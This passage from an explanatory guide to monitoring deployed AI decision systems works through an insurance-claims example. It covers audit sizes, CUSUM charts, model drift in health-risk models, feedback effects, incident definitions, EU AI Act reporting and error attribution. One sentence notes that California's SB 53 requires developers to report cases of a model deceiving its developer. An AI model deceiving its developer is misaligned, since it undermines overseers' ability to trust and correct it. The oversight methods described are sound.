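In the same example, the missed-error share, which is the proportion of accepted recommendations that were wrong, rose from 3.4% to 9.1%. The chance that a control chart detects this rise depends on the size of the audit. The table below gives exact or nearly exact probabilities for a single audit, using the same three-standard-error rule with 3.4% as the average.

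| Accepted claims audited | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting a rise to 9.1% | Chance of detecting a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 56% | 15% |
| 200 | 15 | 82% | 22% |
| 400 | 25 | 98% | 45% |
| 800 | 43 | Over 99.9% | 79% |

An audit of 100 claims would miss the decline almost half the time, so a reassuring result is weak evidence. Even an audit of 400 would miss a rise in the error rate to 6% more than half the time, and that rise would add over 200 errors a quarter. The office should decide what size of decline it can't tolerate before choosing how many files to read.

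These figures assume that the office knows its launch rate exactly, but its first audit only placed that rate between about 1.9% and 5.8%. If the true rate had been 5% all along, about 15% of later audits would raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. In simulations, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*) also found that their method raised too many false alarms when the initial sample was small, but kept to its intended false-alarm rate once the sample was large enough. Extra auditing in the reference period therefore makes every later comparison more reliable.

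### Adding up small differences

A quarterly audit of 400 claims detects the decline reliably but late. The office could spread the same work over the quarter and audit 31 accepted claims a week. An ordinary control chart would then raise an alarm at five errors in a week and take about seven weeks on average to detect the rise in the error rate to 9.1%. It is slow because it uses only the current week's count, so three or four bad weeks in a row raise no alarm if each has fewer than five errors.

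A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. Auditors checking 31 claims a week would find about 1.1 errors at the launch rate and about 2.8 at the higher rate. The office picks a number between the two, such as 2. Each week it adds the errors found to the total, subtracts 2, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The total tends to stay near zero while the error rate is normal and to climb once the rate rises. In this example, the office sets the alarm at 4.

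| Week | Errors found | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 | 4: alarm |

No single week reached five errors, so the ordinary chart would have missed the change. The total was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the change began around week 4, so analysts can start looking there.

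The reset matters because nobody knows in advance when a change will start. Without it, a good first year would build up a large negative total, and a later decline would have to cancel that out before anyone noticed. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the CUSUM as adding up the differences from every possible starting point and taking the largest sum, which is equivalent to using the reset.

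The alarm level sets the trade between delay and false alarms.

| Alarm when the total reaches | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 years | 3.8 weeks |
| 4 | 9 years | 5.0 weeks |
| 5 | 32 years | 6.2 weeks |

Setting the alarm at 4 instead of 3 delays detection by about a week but makes false alarms less than a third as frequent, which seems worthwhile for a claims office. A hospital might prefer the faster alarm. A smaller change, such as a rise to 6%, would still take about 20 weeks to detect with the alarm at 4, compared with 28 on the ordinary weekly chart. The auditors' own delay adds to all these detection times.

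### Allowing for the mix of cases

A CUSUM can also allow for the kind of case. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used this on the output of two commercial AI products that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. They ran old X-rays from two NHS trusts through the products to simulate monitoring. For each abnormality, they first estimated the probability *p* that the AI would report it in a patient of that age and sex. The chart then tested whether the odds of a report had doubled. Each X-ray changed the running total by

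ln(2 ÷ (1 + *p*)) if the AI reported the abnormality, or −ln(1 + *p*) if it did not.

If the expected probability is 10%, a report adds 0.60 and no report subtracts 0.10. If it is 50%, a report adds 0.29 and no report subtracts 0.41, so a result counts for more when it is less expected. A second chart tested whether the odds had halved. The office could use the type of claim instead of age and sex. An override on a windscreen claim would then add more than an override on a water damage claim, and a wet month alone would be much less likely to raise an alarm.

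Luis and colleagues also charted how often eight readers accepted the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, agreement did not change. At the other, it rose from an estimated 71% or so in the first session to 83% in the tenth. No reader's CUSUM crossed a limit, probably because 180 X-rays each were too few, so the trend appeared only when the researchers pooled the four readers. They had no correct answers for these X-rays, so they couldn't tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking it. The readers at the second trust were also more junior and fitted the sessions around their clinical work.

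The study shows that such charts can run inside a hospital, but not how well they catch faults, because nobody had introduced a fault and neither vendor updated its product. The platform also kept raw data for only 30 days, so the second trust's data on X-rays and AI outputs was gone by the time the researchers wanted it.

### Watching many signals at once

An office that charts overrides, review times, confidence and "reject" recommendations for each of five kinds of claim has 20 charts. If each chart gives one false alarm in seven years on average, its chance of a false alarm in any quarter is about 3.5%. The chance of at least one false alarm among all 20 is about 50% a quarter if the charts vary independently. Staff who investigate several false alarms a year may start to ignore all alarms, as doctors do with drug alerts.

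In FAMOS, Luis and colleagues set each chart so that a stable AI would have about a 5% chance of triggering it, and did not correct for running many charts. At that rate, 20 charts would produce one false alarm on average. Four charts raised alarms, three for one product and one for the other, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these may be due to chance.

With 20 charts, the office could bring the overall false alarm rate back to that of a single chart by widening its limits to about 3.8 standard errors. Wider limits also make real changes harder to detect, especially on charts with little data. If the office applied the wider limit to its missed-error audits too, the chance of detecting the rise to 9.1% would fall from 98% to 94% with 400 claims, but from 56% to 30% with 100.

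It is probably better to chart fewer things and respond to early signals only with an extra audit. If the share of "reject" recommendations jumps, auditors could check 200 accepted claims that week, which would give them an 82% chance of detecting a decline as large as the one in the example. A false alarm would then lead to a few days of extra reading instead of a suspension of the system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend deciding in advance what level of each signal requires action, who is responsible and what they should do. They give no universal thresholds, because acceptable error rates and delays depend on how an organisation uses its system and how much capacity it has.

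### Models that declined in service

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to predict which of more than five million patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues examined the model's scores from 2016 to 2020, recalculating those from before the model entered service in 2019. They counted the highest-scoring tenth of patients as high risk.

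| Measure | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| High-risk patients for whom the prediction came true | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| All patients classified correctly | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The second row is the positive predictive value, the share of the model's warnings that are right. As it fell, false positives rose by an estimated 18,288. Overall accuracy didn't change, because fewer patients had the outcome and the model was right about most of those who didn't. An annual review of accuracy alone would have missed this decline.

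Monitoring the inputs would have given a warning of limited use. Kolla and colleagues found a marked shift in 19 input variables, mostly during the pandemic, when office visits and hospital stays fell and telehealth expanded. They retrained the model without the suspect inputs, and the decline was just as large, so removing those variables in response to an input alarm would not have fixed the problem.

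The decline also made one figure that managers used to judge care less reliable. This was the share of high-risk patients who received a palliative care visit. It barely changed, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores, even though the proportion of false positives among the high-risk patients who received a visit rose from 61% to 69%.

Medical models often keep their ability to rank patients even as their risk estimates become wrong. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random one who doesn't. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes models that Davis and colleagues built from 2003 hospital data to predict kidney injury. Up to 2012, the AUC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the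 rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The article also describes a more extreme case from heart surgery in Britain and Ireland, where a model called EuroSCORE predicted an average death rate of 5.6% at the start of the study period, when the true rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the true rate was 2.8%.

The AUC can also be high when the warnings are of little use. In an example from IHI, a model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital passed the usual AUC threshold, but most of the patients it flagged as high risk did not return. The office should therefore chart the figure that matches what its staff act on. For a system that recommends rejecting claims, that figure is the share of "reject" recommendations that are right.

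Some declines make no practical difference. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the risks stated by some delirium and sepsis models had shifted, but that the models were still as useful for clinical decisions as before. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but the investigation may reasonably end with no change.

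### When acting on a prediction changes the result

Someone at a workshop described by Rao and colleagues asked what happens to drift monitoring when organisations act quickly on a system's findings. The main difficulty is that successful action can make a prediction look wrong.

Feng and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians can book a follow-up appointment for anyone at high risk. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without follow-up. If clinicians book appointments for all 100 and this prevents half of those returns, 20 patients return. In the records, only 20% of the flags then appear correct, although 40% were, because a prevented return looks the same as a false alarm.

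A change in trust can therefore look like a change in the model. If clinicians at first book appointments for a random half of the flagged patients, 30 of the 100 will return. If they later trust the model more and book appointments for everyone, only 20 will return. A control chart might raise an alarm even though the model is as accurate as before and patients are better off.

For a related reason, predictions of low risk can look more accurate than they are. Clinicians may still book follow-up for patients rated low-risk who worry them. Those left without an appointment are the safest of the group, so few of them return.

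The most direct solution is to decide at random for some patients. If a hospital books no follow-up for a random 10 of the 100 flagged patients, about 4 will return, and each can count as 10 patients in the calculation. A sample that small would give a very imprecise estimate, and withholding care that probably works is hard to justify.

The 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues examines a less intrusive option: tracking only untreated patients and comparing those with the same predicted risk over time. This can work under either of two conditions, neither of which is easy to check. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded features, whether a patient is treated is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second is that any bias from clinicians using information missing from the records stays constant.

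This method runs short of data when clinicians follow the model closely, so excessive trust in the model can take longer to detect. In one set of simulations, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the true risk then changed most among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than when clinicians relied on the model less, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated.

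How much this matters also depends on the kind of change. In their later paper, Feng and colleagues compared monitoring methods in twelve simulated settings. A method that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change affecting all patients, but one of the slowest in some other settings. The most reliable methods checked for overconfident predictions in each group of patients, but they are harder to interpret, and a problem in one very small group can trigger them.

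Retraining on the altered records can damage the model. If doctors save patients whom a model flagged, the new data will show similar patients usually surviving, and the next version may learn to rate them as low risk. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports that Vaid and colleagues simulated this with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, one retraining reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, by between 9% and 39%. The specificity of a mortality model built after a kidney-injury model was already in use fell by between 8% and 15%.

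Retraining can also help keep a model accurate. In 2022, Feng and colleagues applied their CUSUM to a calculator that estimates the risk of nausea after surgery. The version that nobody updated triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate.

The insurance office largely avoids the problem, because paying or rejecting a claim doesn't change whether the policy covered it. It would face the problem if it used AI to predict burst pipes and sent plumbers to the homes at risk.

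### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Right answers are slow and expensive to obtain. Several methods instead estimate accuracy from data that the office already has, but each depends on something staying the same.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to average the system's stated confidence. If recommendations with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and so on for every level, the average confidence equals the expected accuracy. The method fails when the confidence scores stop being accurate. Suppose the system recommends rejecting 200 damp claims with 95% confidence after a court has ruled that such claims must be paid. The method would estimate that 190 of those recommendations are right, although all 200 are wrong.

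Another method reweights old audit results to match the new mix of claims, as in the earlier calculation that gave 92.8% for a stormy winter. This accounts for a change in the mix but assumes that accuracy within each type of claim is unchanged. It also can't estimate accuracy for a type of claim that the audits never covered.

A third method estimates how common something has become from how often the system flags it. Take the fraud alarm described earlier, which goes off for 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. If it flags 670 of 10,000 claims, the estimated share of fraud is

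(6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%.

That is correct as long as fraudulent claims look the way they used to. Now suppose that fraudsters start using AI-generated photographs, and the alarm catches only 45% of fraudulent claims. If 200 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it will flag 90 of those and 490 honest ones, for a total of 580. The formula then gives a fraud rate of 0.9%. At launch, when 1% of claims were fraudulent, the alarm flagged 585, so the office would conclude that fraud had fallen slightly when it had doubled to 2%.

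The office could also run a second AI model on the same claims and count how often the two disagree. A rise in disagreement means at least one model is making more mistakes or harder claims are coming in. But two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, which this count would miss.

None of these methods can detect a change like the court ruling, because the claims, the recommendations and the confidence scores could be identical before and after it. Someone has to tell the monitoring team about the ruling, or an auditor has to apply it to a real claim.

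These estimates are still useful for choosing which claims to audit. Dolin and colleagues list several ways to work with fewer right answers, including active learning, in which an algorithm selects the cases most informative to check. The office could spend half of its weekly audit on claims where the two models disagree or where the photographs look unlike earlier ones. It should draw the other half at random from all accepted claims and use only that half for the CUSUM, with the alarm level reset for the smaller sample.

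## Counting incidents and near misses

The insurance office's audits measure common errors well but rarely find unusual ones. Suppose three of the 8,800 claims that assessors accept in a quarter go badly wrong in the same unusual way. An audit of 400 accepted claims has only about a 13% chance of including any of them. Seeded cases won't help unless an analyst has already thought of that failure. But one of the three claimants may well phone to complain, and an incident report would record what happened.

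Incident reports also record severity, which an error rate leaves out. In an error rate, wrongly refusing £80 for a windscreen counts the same as wrongly refusing to replace a roof in November.

Automatic monitoring can't fully replace reports from people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It adds that when harm is spread thinly, reports from those affected may be the only way to discover it.

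### Definitions that staff can apply

An incident is an event in which use of the system caused harm. A near miss is an event in which the system would have caused harm if someone had not stopped it. These definitions are too broad to use for counting. The office made 800 wrong final decisions in its launch quarter, and many of them harmed somebody slightly. Asking staff to report every one would produce a poor estimate of something the audit already measures. The office needs a severity scale and should count only events above the lowest level.

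| Level | Harm | Example | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: minor | Small and soon put right | A windscreen payment arrives a week late | Leave it to the audit |
| 2: significant | Real loss or distress that the office can still put right | A family borrows money for repairs after a wrongful rejection | Report it within a week |
| 3: serious | Lasting harm, or one fault affecting many people | A claimant falls ill after a winter in a damp house | Report it the same day |

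Staff rate a near miss by the harm that would probably have followed if nobody had caught the error. Assessors caught about 700 wrong recommendations at launch, but only those that would probably have led to level 2 or 3 harm count as near misses.

The report should also record what prevented the harm, to show whether a safeguard worked or the office was lucky. For example, an assessor might have spotted the error by opening the file as the rules require, or only because they happened to recognise the claimant's street from the evening news.

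Near misses can also disappear because nobody is checking the system's decisions. If the office lets the system decide windscreen claims alone, near misses on those claims will fall to almost zero, and some of the errors that assessors used to catch will become incidents.

Other organisations define AI incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions, including those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and two public collections of AI incidents.

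| Definition | Harm it covers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, harm to property, communities or the environment | Excluded |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Excluded |
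| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment | Included |
| AIAAIC Repository | A sudden event that becomes public and causes, or could cause, harm | Included |

The office's level 3 is fairly close to the EU's "serious incident", while most level 2 events would not qualify. But a law can cover near misses. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, requires them to report some cases of a model deceiving its developer even if nobody was harmed.

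### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (roughly, the companies that develop them) to report serious incidents to a national authority. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. According to the copy of the Act on Springlex (2024), the authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

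The insurance office would be a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own control. According to DLA Piper (2025), a deployer should promptly tell the provider about a serious incident, and cooperate with the authorities if it can't reach the provider. But the office may well fall outside these rules. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists the pricing of life and health insurance as a high-risk use, whereas the office decides storm and motor claims.

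Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its start date is now less clear. In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 73 isn't in the postponed sections, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in those sections. The most natural reading is that hardly any provider has to report before December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that listed systems already on the market by then will face the high-risk requirements only if they are substantially modified afterwards.

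The European Commission's guidance on serious incidents is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not release a draft until 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early October 2026. Mondaq's August update, *EU AI Act News*, covers new guidelines on risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on incidents. Spain's AI supervisor has issued its own reporting guide, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes.

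Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system causes one event, and so could miss harm that builds up. They are mainly concerned with systems that interact, such as the pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices. A single system can cause cumulative harm too. If the office wrongly rejects 300 claims of £200 each, perhaps none of those rejections is serious, but claimants lose £60,000 in total. For this reason, the office's scale puts a fault that affects many people at level 3.

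### What a small count can show

Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions in a quarter and has no serious incidents. The true rate could still be well above zero. If each decision independently has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of a quarter without any is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000.

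This is the rule of three. After *n* decisions without an incident, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% level. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

The rule is much less reassuring for a rare kind of claim. If only 500 of the 10,000 decisions concern subsidence claims, the incident rate for those could be as high as 6 in 1,000. Showing that the overall rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 decisions without an incident. The office would need seven and a half years to make that many, and the vendor would probably have replaced the system several times by then.

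Now suppose the office has three incidents in one quarter and seven in the next, with the same number of claims. Managers will probably want an explanation, but there may be nothing to explain. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, each of the ten incidents was equally likely to fall in either quarter, so the split is like ten coin tosses. The chance of seven or more falling in the second quarter is

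(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 17%.

If one quarter has three incidents, the next would need ten before the chance of seeing a rise at least that large, with no change in the true rate, fell below 5%. The test also misses most real changes. If the true rate doubled from an average of three incidents a quarter to six, comparing two quarters would detect it only about 15% of the time. Adding up several quarters helps, but by then a serious fault may have harmed many more people.

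The coin-toss calculation assumes that incidents are independent. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many. The office can avoid choosing by recording the number of separate faults and the number of claims each one affected. If five of the seven incidents came from one bad update, that quarter had three faults, the same number as the other quarter. The office then has an urgent problem with the update but no sign that faults in general are becoming more common.

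An incident count also has to be divided by the number of cases handled. If the office handled 10,000 claims in the first quarter and 20,000 in the second, an increase from three incidents to seven raises the rate only from 3.0 to 3.5 per 10,000 claims. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, seven or more of the ten incidents would still fall in the second quarter 56% of the time.

The best denominator is the number of decisions that could have caused the harm. For wrongful rejections, that is the number of rejections. Suppose a change in the policy wording doubles rejections from 1,500 to 3,000 a quarter, while the number of claims stays the same and serious wrongful rejections stay at six. The rate per rejection halves, although the rate per claim hasn't changed.

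### When more reports are good news

The office can count only the incidents that somebody reports. If a new manager replaces a four-page form with a short one and thanks people who use it, the count may rise even if the number of incidents doesn't.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 14 |
| Share that staff reported | 15% | 50% |
| Reports | 3 | 7 |

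Reports more than double although incidents fall by 30%. A director who saw only the last row might blame the system or the manager. If staff then became reluctant to report, the number of reports would fall, which would appear to justify the criticism.

Under-reporting also raises the upper limit given by the rule of three. If staff report only one incident in five, three months with 10,000 decisions and no reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 incidents per 10,000 decisions.

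There is little evidence on how many AI incidents go unreported. Nash and colleagues warned about low reporting of problems with medical devices but gave no figure. Sidhu and colleagues say that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, whereas AI has no widely adopted system for this. They reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 leading AI developers and found that six explicitly described channels for reporting problems. The other five may have such channels without mentioning them there. Even people who want to report a problem may not know where to do so. One participant in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues was unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

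The office can estimate its own under-reporting by comparing two sources. Suppose assessors report 12 incidents in a year, and customer complaints reveal 10, of which assessors had already reported 4. Assessors had therefore reported 40% of the incidents that complaints revealed. If they reported 40% of all incidents, the total was

12 ÷ 0.40 = 30.

The two sources together contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 others went unnoticed. The estimate is rough because only four incidents appear in both sources. It is probably too low, because a dramatic incident is more likely both to prompt a complaint and to worry an assessor.

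Severity can help distinguish better reporting from worse performance. Staff can overlook a near miss more easily than a claimant in hospital, so if all the extra reports concern near misses and level 2 events, better reporting is the likelier explanation. If level 3 incidents increase as well, the office should suspect a real decline in performance. The random audit provides another check, since its results don't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

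### What public databases can tell an organisation

Counting incidents is even harder for public databases, because they depend on events becoming known outside the organisation. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from the public. Incident monitoring therefore depends heavily on news coverage, as one participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained.

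This favours some kinds of failure over others. A chatbot that insults a customer makes a good story, and anyone can check the screenshot. An insurer that wrongly rejects 11 claims because its software misreads dates probably won't make the news, and the claimants may not know the insurer used AI.

A rising total in an AI incident database could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage submissions, so a few enthusiastic volunteers could also raise its total. Nobody knows how many decisions AI systems made worldwide in the same period, so the total can't be converted into a rate.

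Combining the databases doesn't solve this, because each uses its own criteria. According to Sidhu and colleagues, even the AI Incident Database has no single system of categories that has been applied to every entry. An analyst comparing this year's share of discrimination cases with last year's might be measuring differences in which entries somebody had classified.

The databases are much more useful as collections of examples. An analyst at the office could read the entries on insurance and lending every few months, ask whether the office's system could fail the same way, and turn the plausible cases into tests.

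### Investigating a serious incident

Suppose the system recommends, with 94% confidence, rejecting a claim for a burst pipe because the damage occurred before the policy began on 1 June. An assessor accepts the recommendation after 35 seconds. The elderly claimant spends three weeks without heating and ends up in hospital, and her son complains.

The investigator first preserves the evidence, since routine deletion may destroy it within weeks. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping the system's inputs and dated records of changes to the system and to working procedures, in addition to what the office's log already holds. They also recommend storing logs so that any tampering can be detected. An AI agent can take many actions on its own, and the log has to cover those too.

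The investigator then reconstructs what happened before trying to explain it. The plumber's invoice is dated 04/09, meaning 4 September. The saved recommendation shows that the system read this as 9 April. The version field shows that the vendor had updated the software six weeks earlier. The old version reads the same invoice correctly.

The incident report needs several dates, and some may be uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues suggest marking each date as known, estimated or unknown. They also point out that the "end date" in the European Commission's template could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. These could be weeks apart at the office, so the office should record both dates.

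A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards through everything that had to go wrong, which helps the investigator look beyond the last person who touched the file. Here, the system had to misread the date *and* the assessor had to accept the result. The misreading reached real claims because the update changed how the system read dates *and* nobody tested the update on British invoices. The assessor missed the error, perhaps because the screen showed the reason for rejection but not the invoice. Where two failures were necessary, preventing either one would have prevented the harm, so the office could improve the tests, the screen or both.

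Next, the investigator searches past decisions for the same pattern. The office has handled about 4,600 claims since the update, and the system recommended rejecting 46 of them because the damage supposedly predated the policy. In 19 of the 46, the system had misread the date. Assessors caught 8 of these errors, mostly recording the reason for the override as "other", but the office wrongly rejected the other 11 claims. It can now pay those 11 claimants, ten of whom had not complained.

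The search also has to cover errors in the claimant's favour. If damage happened on 9 April and the invoice is dated 09/04, the system would read the date as 4 September and might recommend paying for damage that happened before the policy began. Complaints and appeals won't reveal these errors, so the office has to search its approved claims.

Some patterns, such as the system misunderstanding sarcasm in a claimant's letter, don't correspond to any field in the log, so an analyst may have to read a random sample of claims. If 300 past claims contain no example, then by the rule of three up to 1% of claims could still be affected, or 100 in a quarter.

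Finally, the office adds the pattern to its tests, so every new version must read invoices with dates in both orders before it handles real claims. The analysts also plant a few misread dates in real work to find out whether assessors catch them on the redesigned screen. The office should tell the vendor as well, because other customers' systems may have the same fault.

### When one event should change trust at once

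A single incident is weak evidence about an error rate, but it can reveal a fault that makes the old rate irrelevant. A system that misread an invoice dated 04/09 will misread the next one in the same way, however accurate it was last quarter. As soon as the investigator confirms the fault, assessors should check the dates themselves on every claim where timing matters. They can keep relying on the system for windscreen claims that don't depend on a date.

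The office should also act at once if the event shows that a safeguard doesn't work. Suppose the system is only allowed to advise, but a software error lets it send rejection letters without anyone's approval. The office should act even if the first letter was correct, because it had judged the system safe on the assumption that a person would check each decision.

Some harms, such as a claimant's death after a wrongful rejection, are so severe that the office would never knowingly accept a second case. It may then be right to restrict the system during the investigation, even if the system turns out not to have been at fault. Unlike a death, the restriction can be reversed, and it only gives assessors some extra work.

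An incident can also justify a large change in trust when the office has little experience with that kind of claim. Suppose the office thinks there is a 90% chance that the system causes a serious incident once in 100,000 subsidence claims, and a 10% chance that it does so once in 1,000. One incident then occurs in the first 1,000 claims. That result has a probability of about 1% under the lower rate and 37% under the higher one. The chance that the higher rate is correct therefore rises from 10% to

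(0.10 × 0.37) ÷ (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 80%.

The same event would matter much less for motor claims if the office already expected about three such incidents a quarter. People may still want to stop using the system, as the experiments on algorithm aversion would suggest, especially if the mistake was embarrassing. The office would still have reason to compensate the claimant and record the incident, but a familiar kind of error, at a rate the office had already accepted, is not by itself a reason to trust the system less.

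A near miss needs the same response as an incident if only luck prevented the harm. If the claimant's son had happened to phone on the day of the rejection, an assessor might have corrected the date before the house got cold, but the system would still have misread the next invoice.

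## Tracing a change in results to its causes

Between the two quarters compared earlier, the share of the insurance office's claims that ended in a wrong decision rose from 8% to 12%. Managers have to decide whether to call the vendor, train the assessors or accept that the claims have become harder. An attribution analysis divides such a change among its possible causes: the mix of cases, the system, the people and the process.

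The analyst first checks that there is a rise to explain. If auditors reviewed 300 overrides and 400 acceptances in each quarter, the 95% range for the rise runs from about 1 to 7 percentage points. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, which covers credit-scoring models, Wang (2026) checks at this stage whether the range excludes zero and whether all of it lies beyond the limit the organisation has set. In one simulated example, a model's performance had fallen by 20.5% against a limit of 20%, but the range included values on both sides of the limit. Wang recommends monitoring such a model more often and not searching for causes yet. An office that tolerated a rise of 2 points would be in the same position, because 2 falls within the range of 1 to 7. It could still reasonably look for causes, since the auditors have already read the files.

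The result to explain should be one that the decision affects directly. Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that attributing outcomes such as deaths or the total cost of care to an AI tool requires a strong study design and adjustment for patients' risk. For the office, the number of wrong decisions is a better result to trace than the number of lost customers, because customers may have left over the premium.

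### Sorting the errors claim by claim

Two reviewers read every audited claim in which the recommendation or the final decision was wrong, and record what failed.

| What failed | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong data | A clerk typed the wrong start date for the policy |
| Wrong recommendation | The system misread a clear invoice |
| Right recommendation reversed | An assessor rejected a valid claim that the system would have paid |
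| Wrong recommendation missed | An assessor accepted "reject" although the exclusion didn't apply |
| Process failure | A backlog rule closed the claim before anyone opened it |

One claim can belong in several rows. The clerk's typing error may lead the system to recommend "reject", and the assessor may then accept that recommendation. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a similar path to harm in healthcare. A weakness arises in the data or design, appears in the AI's output, gets past the people who handle it, changes a decision and may end in harm. Real events can skip stages or branch, so the reviewers should mark every stage where something failed.

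A form that allowed only one cause per claim would distort the results when the system makes an error and an assessor accepts it. Reviewers would attribute the error only to the system if they always chose the earliest fault, or only to the assessor if they always chose the last.

The counts also need the same scaling as the audit totals. In the later quarter, the auditors would find about 100 wrongful overrides and 36 missed errors, but the full quarter had about 400 wrongful overrides and 800 missed errors.

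To check their agreement, the reviewers sort the same errors separately before discussing them. Suppose they consider 100 errors and ask of each whether the data was wrong. Both answer yes for 12 and no for 76, so they agree on 88. That sounds impressive, but each of them said yes only 18 times, and two people who said yes at random that often would agree on about 70.5% of the errors (0.18² + 0.82²). A measure called Cohen's kappa gives the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved:

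κ = (0.88 − 0.705) ÷ (1 − 0.705) = 0.59.

Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and chance alone would give 0. With a kappa of 0.59, the office shouldn't give much weight to a small change in the share of data errors. The 12 disagreements are probably more useful than the kappa itself. If most concern smudged invoices, the reviewers can write a rule, such as that the system is at fault whenever a person could have read the date, and test it on a new batch. For ordered categories, such as the three severity levels, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest it as one way to check agreement on their own five-point scale.

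Definitions can also shift from one quarter to the next. A team could detect this by mixing 30 errors from the launch quarter into each new batch without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

### Dividing the rise from 8% to 12%

Sorting shows what failed in each claim, but it doesn't fully explain why the total rose. Missed errors went from 300 to 800, partly because assessors caught a smaller share and partly because there were more errors to catch. To separate these two causes, the analyst goes back to the three quantities that determine the final error rate.

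| | Launch quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate, *e* | 10% | 16% |
| Catch rate, *h* | 70% | 50% |
| Wrongful override rate, *f* | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Final error rate, *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f* | 8% | 12% |

If an analyst starts from the launch quarter and changes one quantity at a time, the effect attributed to each quantity depends on the order of the changes. Raising the system's error rate to 16% first takes the final error rate from 8.0% to 9.5%. Lowering the catch rate to 50% then takes it to 12.7%, so the fall in the catch rate accounts for 3.2 points. If the analyst lowers the catch rate first, the final error rate goes from 8.0% to 10.0%, and the same fall accounts for only 2.0 points.

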